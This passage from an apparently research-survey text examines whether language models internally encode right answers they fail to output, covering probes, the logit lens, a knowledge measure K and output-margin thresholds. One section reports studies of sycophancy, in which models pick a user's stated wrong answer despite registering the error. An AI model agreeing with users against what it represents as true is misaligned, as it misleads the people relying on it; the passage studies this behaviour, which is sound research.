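The two versions give the same four answers, half of them wrong. But a linear probe trained on the first version's states would learn to read the first number and reach an AUC of 1, while no probe on the second version's states could exceed 0.5. The margin has an AUC of 0.75 in the first version, because an outweighed signal still affects the logits, and 0.5 in the second. A probe therefore has to outperform the margin as well as the model's answers.

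The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of layer. If the examples are always wrong, as in the main experiment by Halawi and colleagues, only the two middle rows occur, and a probe on the erased states would reach an AUC of 1 by reading the wrong label and reversing it. Training a probe only on correct examples can cause the opposite mistake. The training states are then (3, 5) and (−3, −5), so the probe weights the two numbers 3 to 5. On the state (3, −5), it computes 3 × 3 − 5 × 5 = −16 and predicts "Negative", which is the model's wrong answer, even though the right one is still in the state.

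A good test would use prompts whose wrong labels don't reveal the right ones. The labels could be random, or several categories could be swapped differently in each prompt. We would train one probe per layer to predict a text's true category, then score it on new texts that the model answers wrongly. If scores were about as high in the upper layers as in the middle ones, and above the output baseline, the earlier answer would still be present but outweighed. If they fell to the baseline in the upper layers, the answer would have been erased, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. If they were already low in the middle layers, there would be no sign of an earlier answer to override.

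Even if it scores highly, the probe might be working out the category itself from what the state still contains about the text. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this possibility for sums. Probes in deeper layers predicted the right result with over 90% accuracy, even when the model's own answer was wrong. The paper considers it more plausible that the probes refined partial, noisy information than that they found a finished answer.

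### The closest existing tests

Nobody appears to have published this test for misleading few-shot prompts. In the closest experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained the name Bob. Each model had a separate version for each of 12 datasets. In the addition task, for example, a model given a prompt with Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

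They then trained linear probes on the last layer's states to predict the truth. The probes had an average AUC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's, so the right answer was about as readable from the last layer even when the models had learned to give a different one. Part of this result could come from probes predicting Bob's answers and reversing the prediction. A last-layer probe for Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth on average, but 0.26 on the squaring task, where reversing it would give 0.74.

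Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the true answer. In later layers, they sometimes gave Bob's answer, as in the numerical example with weights of 3 and 5. A last-layer probe trained with labels from Bob's own prompts could still find the true answer, so these transfer failures don't show that the upper layers erase it.

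This is good evidence that upper layers outweigh the earlier answer, but it comes from models that learned their errors through further training. Copying heads that respond to forty wrong examples in the prompt may affect the earlier answer differently.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong, until the models had memorised the errors. One model had four layers and added four-digit numbers. On the memorised errors, the logit lens gave the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time just before the last layer. After that layer, it gave the memorised wrong digit nearly every time. This is a clear override, but the logit lens doesn't show whether the correct digit is still encoded after the last layer. Du and colleagues used the lens for addition because it needs no training, whereas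 a trained probe could predict the first digit well just by memorising combinations of the input digits.

Du and colleagues also trained linear probes on an eight-layer model that answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" For questions where the model had memorised a wrong name, the probe at layer 5 found the correct one just over 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. When they removed information about the intermediate person (Adam's mentor), the model also became worse at recalling the memorised name, so it needed part of the correct computation to produce the wrong answer. An override that draws on the right answer in this way would work less well if the model erased that answer early.

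Two results from few-shot prompts also suggest that competing answers can coexist near the output. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) replaced the labels in the examples with arbitrary symbols and examined the tokens that correspond to the main directions in each layer's states. The original labels became dominant at layer 24 and still competed with the symbols in the final layers. The symbols were the right answers in this task, so the model had to override the older association. Jiao and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict which operations the examples contained. The probes found both the right and the corrupted operation, and their confidence became more stable in later layers. However, both operations were in the prompt, so finding them does not show that the model had ever selected the right one.

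### When the right answer never leads

Models also give wrong answers to agree with a user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added statements such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. On average, seven models with about 7 billion parameters each chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. To follow the choice through the layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and rescaled the logits of the four options:

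decision score = (option's logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The leading option always scores 1 and the last-placed option scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right option nor the one the user favoured was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. The right option then gained a strong lead if the prompt left out the user's opinion. When the prompt included that opinion, the model's preference moved towards the user's option from around layer 16. That option dominated from about layer 19, which is still in the middle third of the model.

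Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But their curves show that the right option never built up a strong lead when the user had stated an opinion. For these prompts, the evidence fits better with the model never forming the right answer than with it forming that answer and later overriding it. A trained probe might still find the right option.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the user's error. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that respond most to a user's wrong belief also respond most to standalone false statements. When Pandey set these shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B, the model's rate of agreement with wrong beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging standalone statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the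 model avoid agreeing with a user who is wrong.

That result doesn't require a fully formed correct answer in the middle layers. Pandey used the logit lens to look for such an answer in three models, and the excess of the middle-layer peak fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Halawi and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear effect of size on overthinking in models of up to 20 billion parameters. The rise and fall they found may therefore not generalize well to larger models, or to prompts in which a user states an opinion.

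### Reading and writing the first answer token

Models also get facts wrong when nothing in the prompt misleads them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) covers such errors in eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ruscio and Thompson asked each model 500 questions about people, books and other subjects, after three solved examples. The models answered 14% to 28% correctly, which left 358 to 426 failures per model at the first answer token.

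Ruscio and Thompson distinguish between "read" and "write". The right token is readable if a named reader can decode it from intermediate states. The model writes it if it has the highest final logit among content tokens, which contain at least one letter or digit. Writing depends on the selection margin:

selection margin = logit of right token − highest logit of any other content token

A negative margin means that another token scores higher than the right one, so the right token does not come first in the output baseline for any of the failures.

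To count as readable, the right token had to score higher than up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys came from other birthplaces. The score of each token was its highest at any layer between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. Ruscio and Thompson used three readers:

- the logit lens;
- a tuned reader, which works much like the tuned lens;
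- a probe trained to score right tokens above decoys.

They also trained a control probe in the same way, but with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right in each training question.

The logit lens read the right token in 23% to 42% of failures, the tuned reader in 33% to 43%, and the trained probe in 27% to 31%. The control probe did so in 10% to 15%, which is close to guessing, since a random ranking with eight decoys puts the right token first one time in nine, or 11%. The trained probe's lead of 14 to 21 points over the control is therefore a fairer measure of what it detected than its full score. The three readers succeeded on partly different failures, and all three read the right token in only 10% to 16% of all failures.

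These scores don't show whether the upper layers erase the answer or outweigh it, because each score uses the best layer in a band that starts in the middle of the model. The signal does affect the output, though. In failures where the logit lens could read the right token, Ruscio and Thompson removed that token's direction from the state at the layer where the lens read it best. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing an equal amount in a random direction changed it by less than 0.1.

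### Raising the right token's score

The last state determines the right token's logit through a quantity that Ruscio and Thompson call answer support. This is the length of the normalised state along the direction of the token's unembedding row:

logit of right token = answer support × length of token's row

For each failure, they changed the state along this direction until its support for the answer matched the median among the model's successes. The correct token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. Adjusting support for the wrong token that had ranked first to a typical level instead corrected only 3% to 8% of failures.

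Simple arithmetic largely predicts whether the edit succeeds. Suppose the two tokens' rows have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.25. The right token's logit is 10, its rival's is 13, and the edit's target for the right token is 15. Raising the right token by 5 also raises the rival by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, to 14.25, so the right token wins. If the logits start at 12 and 15, the margin is the same, but the right token rises by only 3 and the rival ends at 15.75, so the edit fails. The same calculation predicted nearly every outcome in the real models, and the edit never succeeded when the formula put the original rival ahead.

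Making the edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, and the same method could raise a wrong token. The edit's success shows that more support at the readout would be enough to change the first token, but not that the model had been about to give the right answer.

The edit repaired failures less often when the logit lens could read the answer, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had been close to giving that answer. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin, and the gap was 7 to 16 points across all eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the edit repaired 75% of the readable failures and 92% of the others. Some of these comparisons are provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up a few records. Five Qwen3 models with more careful record-keeping showed the same tendency, although the difference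 was statistically clear in only three.

The Qwen3 results suggest a reason. At similar margins, the right token had more support in readable failures, so its rival must usually have had a high logit as well. These failures resemble the second numerical case, in which the right token starts higher than its rival but ends up lower after the edit. Ruscio and Thompson caution that their comparison doesn't establish this as the cause.

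Correcting the first token often wasn't enough to correct the whole answer. After the edit, the models went on to write a correct full answer in only 30% to 38% of the original failures. Many names share a first token, and the edit does nothing to the tokens that follow. The edit was also less effective in smaller Qwen3 models, fixing the first token in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

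These figures replace those of an earlier version, in which Ruscio and Thompson mistakenly normalised the last state twice. The logits they reconstructed for Qwen2.5-3B therefore matched the model's own top token only 16% of the time. They concluded that raising the right token's support almost never worked in that model. In the corrected experiment, which also used different prompts, it worked in 91% of failures, and they withdrew their division of models into two types.

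Part of the wrong token's advantage doesn't depend on the question. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the readout to the final state averaged over all questions, the winning wrong token still had an advantage in 67% to 82% of failures. Common tokens tended to have higher logits in this average. But removing the direction associated with token frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of failures, so the main problem was too little support specific to the fact.

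To find out where that support comes from, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as "Question:" instead of "Q:", and found 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model. They copied the state at three quarters of the model's depth from the successful prompt into the failing one and ran the remaining layers as usual. The right token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. For most of these facts, the last quarter of the layers produced the right token once it received enough support from the earlier layers.

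## Measuring knowledge that the model does not express

Ruscio and Thompson counted a question as a failure if a wrong first token had the highest logit. This test shows which answer the model is about to write, but not whether it would recognize the right one if given it. Comparing what a model holds internally with what it expresses requires a measure that covers whole answers and works the same way for hidden states and output probabilities.

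### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined such a measure for facts with a single right answer, such as who wrote a book. They take a question, a set of plausible answers and a scoring method that gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

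Each wording of the right answer counts separately. For the location of the Empire State Building, "NYC" and "New York City" should both score higher than "Paris". If every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, K is 1, and the model has full knowledge of the fact under that scoring method. The definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing to save computing time.

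K resembles AUC, except that it only compares answers to the same question. Suppose every answer to an easy question scores 0.9 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.1. If three of four answers to the easy question are right, but only one of four answers to the hard one, the AUC over all eight answers is 0.75, but K is 0 for both questions because no right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

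A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. Hidden knowledge exists if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to put down to chance:

average K (internal) > highest average K (external) + margin

Nobody can try every external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three:

- the answer probability, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens;
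- the length-normalised probability, which takes the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage;
- the truth score, for which the model sees the question with a proposed answer and has to label it correct or incorrect. The score is the probability of "correct".

### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. In 1,000 attempts, Google's Gemma-2-9B never answered "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added it to the answers the model gave. They also counted "Volvo" as right.

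| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Truth score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
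| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Under the answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correct pairs. "Volvo Buses" ranks last and adds none. Normalising for length reduces the count to two, because it raises the score of "BMW Group" more than that of the shorter "Volvo". The truth score ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, for a total of five. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", which does not count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

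All of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a yes/no classifier with the usual cut-off would reject all six answers, but K depends only on the order of the scores. Gekhman and colleagues present the question as a case in which the model encodes a fact but fails to express it. The example illustrates the measure well, but it is weak evidence about what Gemma knows, because a much simpler rule, preferring answers that repeat a word from the question, also reaches 8/8. Both right answers contain "Volvo", and none of the wrong ones do.

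### A thousand answers to each question

The main experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions per model. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. A question about a spouse has billions of possible answers, compared with only about 200 for a question about a capital city.

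For each question, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then sampled 1,000 more answers. The true answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded every answer against the true one. Simple text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the right answers, depending on the relation, because the models often worded them differently.

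The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model's top answer was right for all of these questions. If the training set had mixed facts the model knew with facts it didn't, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which doesn't help rank answers to the same question.

A trained probe could also pick up facts from its own training set. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and other entities in the training questions out of the test. They also trained classifiers on the words of the same questions and answers, and on the averaged input embeddings, which are the model's states before the first layer. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers were 49% to 51% accurate, while the probe was 64% accurate. The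 probe therefore used information that simple classifiers did not get from the text alone, although it was still wrong about a third of the time.

### The size of the gap

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score by 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so if the external K were 0.60, a 14% gap would mean a probe K of 0.68. The difference was statistically significant for every combination of model and relation. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%. This is close to the gap for the much smaller Llama, so size alone does not explain the differences between models.

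The truth score was the best external score in every case. Llama's gap is small only because of this score, since the probe beat Llama's other two external scores by much more. The truth score and the probe both rate an answer that is already in the model's input, whereas the answer probability measures how likely the model is to write that answer. Comparing the probe with the answer probability therefore mixes the difference between hidden states and output with the difference between recognizing an answer and producing it.

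The choice of candidate answers also puts answer probability at a disadvantage. Most of the wrong answers were included because the model tends to write them, but the researchers often had to add the true answer because the model never wrote it. On those questions, a score based on how likely the model is to write an answer will almost certainly rank the true one low.

Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since a better probe might find more hidden knowledge. But a better external score could also shrink the gap, and Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

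Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and used the one that did best on a separate set of questions. K typically rose until layer 11 or 12 of 32, then stayed roughly level, often dropping slightly in the last layers. A linear probe can thus rank answers almost as well from the upper layers as from the best layer.

However, the model reaches these states after reading a candidate answer, whereas Gemma starts to write "BMW" from an earlier state, before any answer is in the text. The experiment does not show that the right answer was decodable from that earlier state, in the upper layers or elsewhere. It also does not identify what keeps the model from giving the right answer, so hidden knowledge in this sense is not necessarily suppressed. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage may concentrate the probability on a single answer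 or favor fluent answers over accurate ones, but they did not test either idea.

### Right answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues give two figures for how often the probe recognized an answer that the model failed to produce:

- In 9% of questions, the model never generated the true answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one.
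- In 7.2% of questions, the model generated no right answer in any wording and gave the true answer a probability below 0.01, but the probe ranked every pair correctly.

The Volvo B58 question fits the description of the 9%, since the model never produced "Volvo Buses". It can't be among the 7.2%, because the model did produce "Volvo". The limit of 0.01 should make little difference, because an answer with that probability has only a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Nearly every answer that never appeared must therefore have a probability below 0.01.

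Some of these successes could be luck. A random ranking would put a given right answer above four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, one time in five, but above 249 wrong candidates only one time in 250. By the grading figures, the spouse questions had more than 200 answers each on average, so luck probably explains few of the successes there. It could explain more of them on questions with few candidates.

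A probe that recognizes right answers could also help choose among a model's sampled answers. On average, the three models' top answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most common of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, choosing the most probable one to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest to 23.7%. At least one sample was right for 44.3% of questions, so the probe picked a right answer in only about half the cases where it could have. When the researchers added the true answer to the samples, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time.

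Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained least from this method, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap of the three and rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. The reason may be that K depends on the ranking of the whole list, whereas only the top answer matters when choosing one. Suppose there are two right answers, R1 and R2, and three wrong ones, W1, W2 and W3, which make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The ranking W1, R1, R2, W2, W3 has four pairs in the right order, compared with three for R1, W1, W2, W3, R2, but only the latter has a right answer at the top.

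### Reading the answer's own tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already used probes to choose between sampled answers. They mainly asked whether a probe could detect errors in a model's long, free-form answers. They probed the tokens that determine whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whereas earlier researchers had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the question.

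They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which each have 32 layers, and used validation data to pick the best layer for each token position. Middle to later layers often did best. The probes read the output of the MLP blocks, but preliminary tests showed no significant difference when probes read the full residual stream instead. The table gives AUCs for the instruction-tuned models on trivia questions, on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions, and on math problems. The output baseline is the best of six scores based on logits or on asking the model whether its answer is true.

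| Model | Task | Output baseline | Probe at last token | Probe at answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pronouns | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B | Math | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Whether a probe outperforms the output baseline can depend on which token it reads. On Mistral's trivia answers, a probe at the last token does worse than the baseline, while a probe at the answer token does much better. The gap on trivia is much smaller for Llama than for Mistral, and Gekhman and colleagues later found the same with K.

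But these AUCs compare answers to different questions, so a probe can score well by telling easy questions from hard ones. For Mistral, a probe at the end of a trivia question, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of 0.76. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking each answer only against other answers to the same question.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked "Blaenavon", the correct answer. On trivia questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once, the probe's choice was right 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the model's top answer and 15% for a random pick.

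A majority vote is wrong by definition in this group, so the comparison makes the model's output look as bad as possible. On questions the model answers correctly at least half the time but not always, a majority vote was right in 99% of cases and the probe in only 89%. Over all trivia questions, the probe raised Mistral's accuracy from 63% to 71%, while a majority vote reached 67%. For the base version of Mistral, the probe did slightly worse than the model's top answer, at 62% compared with 63%. A probe can find the right answer to some questions the model gets wrong, but most of the large improvement in one group disappears in the average over all questions.

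### One signal or several

If a model had a general internal sense of truth, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but they counted reversed predictions as successes, so an AUC of 0.4 became 0.6. After they subtracted the AUC of their strongest logit baseline, little was left for most pairs of datasets. The probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that the models have several skill-specific signals of truth. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, so its success is compatible with that conclusion.

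Even on factual questions, a probe can rely on different kinds of information. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied this in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They prevented all later positions from attending to the question's key words, in every layer up to the one they probed. Some of the probe's predictions changed, so they depended on the link between question and answer. Others hardly changed, even when the model saw the answer without any question. These cases mostly involved obscure entities, and the model answered them less accurately.

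This is a problem for any claim about rare facts. To know that Blaenavon is the right answer, a model has to connect it with the question. If the probe gives the same result without the question, it may only be detecting which answers look more like invented ones. Gekhman and colleagues used mostly hard questions, and their check on the words and input embeddings does not cover what later layers might compute from the answer alone. Recalculating K with the questions removed would show how much of the ranking depends on them.

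Some evidence suggests that a model's states contain information about its own knowledge that another model's states lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own states with probes on another model's states, both trained to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On factual questions where the two models disagreed, the probes on the model's own states did about 5% better. They did no better in mathematical reasoning.

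### Finding a fact without reporting it

A model can also fail to report a fact that is in its prompt. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers and asked for the value that matched a given key. In a second task, they asked a question and supplied 30 documents, only one of which was relevant. They trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the position of the relevant pair or document from the state at the prompt's last token. They reported results for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma.

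For the identifiers, the best layer's probe almost always found the right position, even when the model gave a wrong answer or denied that the information was there. Probe accuracy peaked by layer 13 of 32. For documents, the best probe was also always more accurate than the model. When the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, however, probe accuracy fell after its peak, so some of the information became harder to read in later layers. The models also tended to answer less accurately for positions where probe accuracy peaked at a later layer.

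The probe and the models had different tasks in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, who describe the models as knowing but not telling. The probe had to name one of 100 positions, which takes less than 7 bits of information, while the models had to write an identifier that contains 128 bits. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate the right passage and still fail to turn it into an answer. They did not ask the models for the position, so there is no output baseline for it. By Gekhman and colleagues' definition, this would count as hidden knowledge only if a probe ranked the identifiers themselves better than the output did.

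### Stored facts and recalled facts

Unexpressed knowledge can also be detected from a model's behavior alone. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without looking at hidden states, which let them include closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions for each. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of two tests in more than half of eight attempts, excluding answers too vague to grade. In one test, the model had to complete the fact given the original article up to the word before the answer. In the other, it had to answer a question placed after the same text.

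The model counts as knowing the fact only if it also answers four questions correctly without that text. Two follow the article's direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all facts when they had to answer immediately.

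The definitions account for some of this difference. A fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the four questions independently, it would pass them all only 66% of the time. The article text could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess.

Other comparisons use the same definition throughout. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. As Google's Gemma 3 models increased in size from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

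The gap between probe scores and answers is also large for rare facts in models whose training data is public. For *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about entities that appear exactly once in the training text of OLMo 2. They report that probes separated these facts with a score of 84%, while the models expressed only 54% of them. The two figures measure different things, so their difference is not comparable with a gap in K. The gap narrowed with model size. On questions drawn from web pages, without solved examples in the prompt, the 7B model scored 83% by probe and 70% by answer, while the 32B model scored 78% by probe and 80% by answer.

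The studies agree most clearly that models recognize more correct answers than they produce. Gekhman and colleagues found that the truth score ranked answers better than the answer probability did for every model and relation. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern in reverse questions, which run in the opposite direction from the article. Most models had more trouble recalling answers to these than to direct questions, but reverse questions were no harder when the right answer was among several options.

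Studies differ on whether hidden states are needed to bring out facts that a model stores but does not express. When Calderon and colleagues let models built for step-by-step reasoning think before answering, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts which seem accessible only through a model's internal states may also come out in the right context. Gekhman and colleagues drew all 1,000 samples for each question from the same prompt. To find out how many of the answers behind their 9% figure the model could give, we would have to repeat those questions with an article's text or with time to think.

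## How much the output probabilities already show

A model assigns a probability to every option, so anyone with access to those probabilities can use them to rank cases without examining the model's hidden states. The strongest recent objection to claims of hidden knowledge is that a probe must outperform this ranking, rather than only the model's chosen answer.

### A threshold in the wrong place

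Suppose a model judges six statements by answering Yes or No. The margins of Yes over No are 6, 5 and 4 for the three true statements, and 4.5, 3 and 2 for the three false ones. All six margins are above zero, so the model answers Yes every time and is right three times. But in eight of the nine pairs of a true and a false statement, the true one has the larger margin (the exception is 4 against 4.5), which gives an AUC of 0.89. If we count an answer as Yes only when the margin exceeds 3.5, five of the six answers are right.

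Villuri and colleagues found the same fault in Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Its margins had an AUC of 0.887 but averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, compared with about three in the example. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The threshold was close to 2.93 in every round. Splitting the cases at the median margin worked just as well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

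Simple statistics explain how an AUC of 0.887 becomes an accuracy of 81%. The average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If the margins in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(1.72/√2) ≈ 0.89

accuracy at the best threshold = Φ(1.72/2) ≈ 0.81

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Both results match the measured values, so the new threshold performed about as well as any threshold on the margin could.

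The probe at layer 18 of 28 had an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. Moving the threshold therefore recovers 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. The other 9 may be partly due to the probe being applied at the answer token, whereas the model computes its margin one position earlier.

Adding solved examples to the prompt has much the same effect as changing the threshold. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. When Villuri and colleagues instead let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy reached 90.2%, more than any single threshold on the original margins can achieve. Reasoning probably adds computation that the immediate answer lacks.

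To see how far this explanation extends, they varied the wording, answer labels and option order for five models from three families. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy depended mainly on how far the average margin was from zero. Accuracy was close to chance when the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did.

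In the other 30 combinations, the labels were arbitrary symbols such as "A" and "B". With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but reversing the answers would. The model had evidently distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones but swapped their labels.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training after the initial text-prediction stage might keep models from expressing what they know. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the version of Qwen3-0.6B without this later training also answered YES almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

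### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers are no better than chance, the AUCs of the margin and the best probe can help identify the reason. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither would help |

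"Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the margin shows. A real model can also be in more than one regime. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic questions, but the probe's lead over the margin points to a smaller concealed part. That lead is much smaller in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
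| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

For the two larger models, the probes read the last token of the prompt, at a layer that Villuri and colleagues chose using only the training structures. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of hidden knowledge.

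The probe's lead over the margin shrinks in larger models partly because the margin's AUC is already closer to perfect. At 0.6B, the margin is 0.113 short of a perfect AUC, and the probe closes about two thirds of that gap. At 8B, the gap is only 0.020, and the probe closes 40% of it. The probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, but counting only the model's errors makes the probe look more useful than it is. Over all questions, the probe was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the model.

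Logic questions have another weakness, since a false conclusion can sound implausible even without the premises. Villuri and colleagues therefore added a maze task. An ant moves from the origin of a grid in steps such as "3 units left", and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every false position was the true end point of another path of the same length, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

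Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, with the best result again at layer 18. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task. A model that can only partly solve a problem may therefore hold information in its middle layers that hardly affects its output.

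### Features of the written answer

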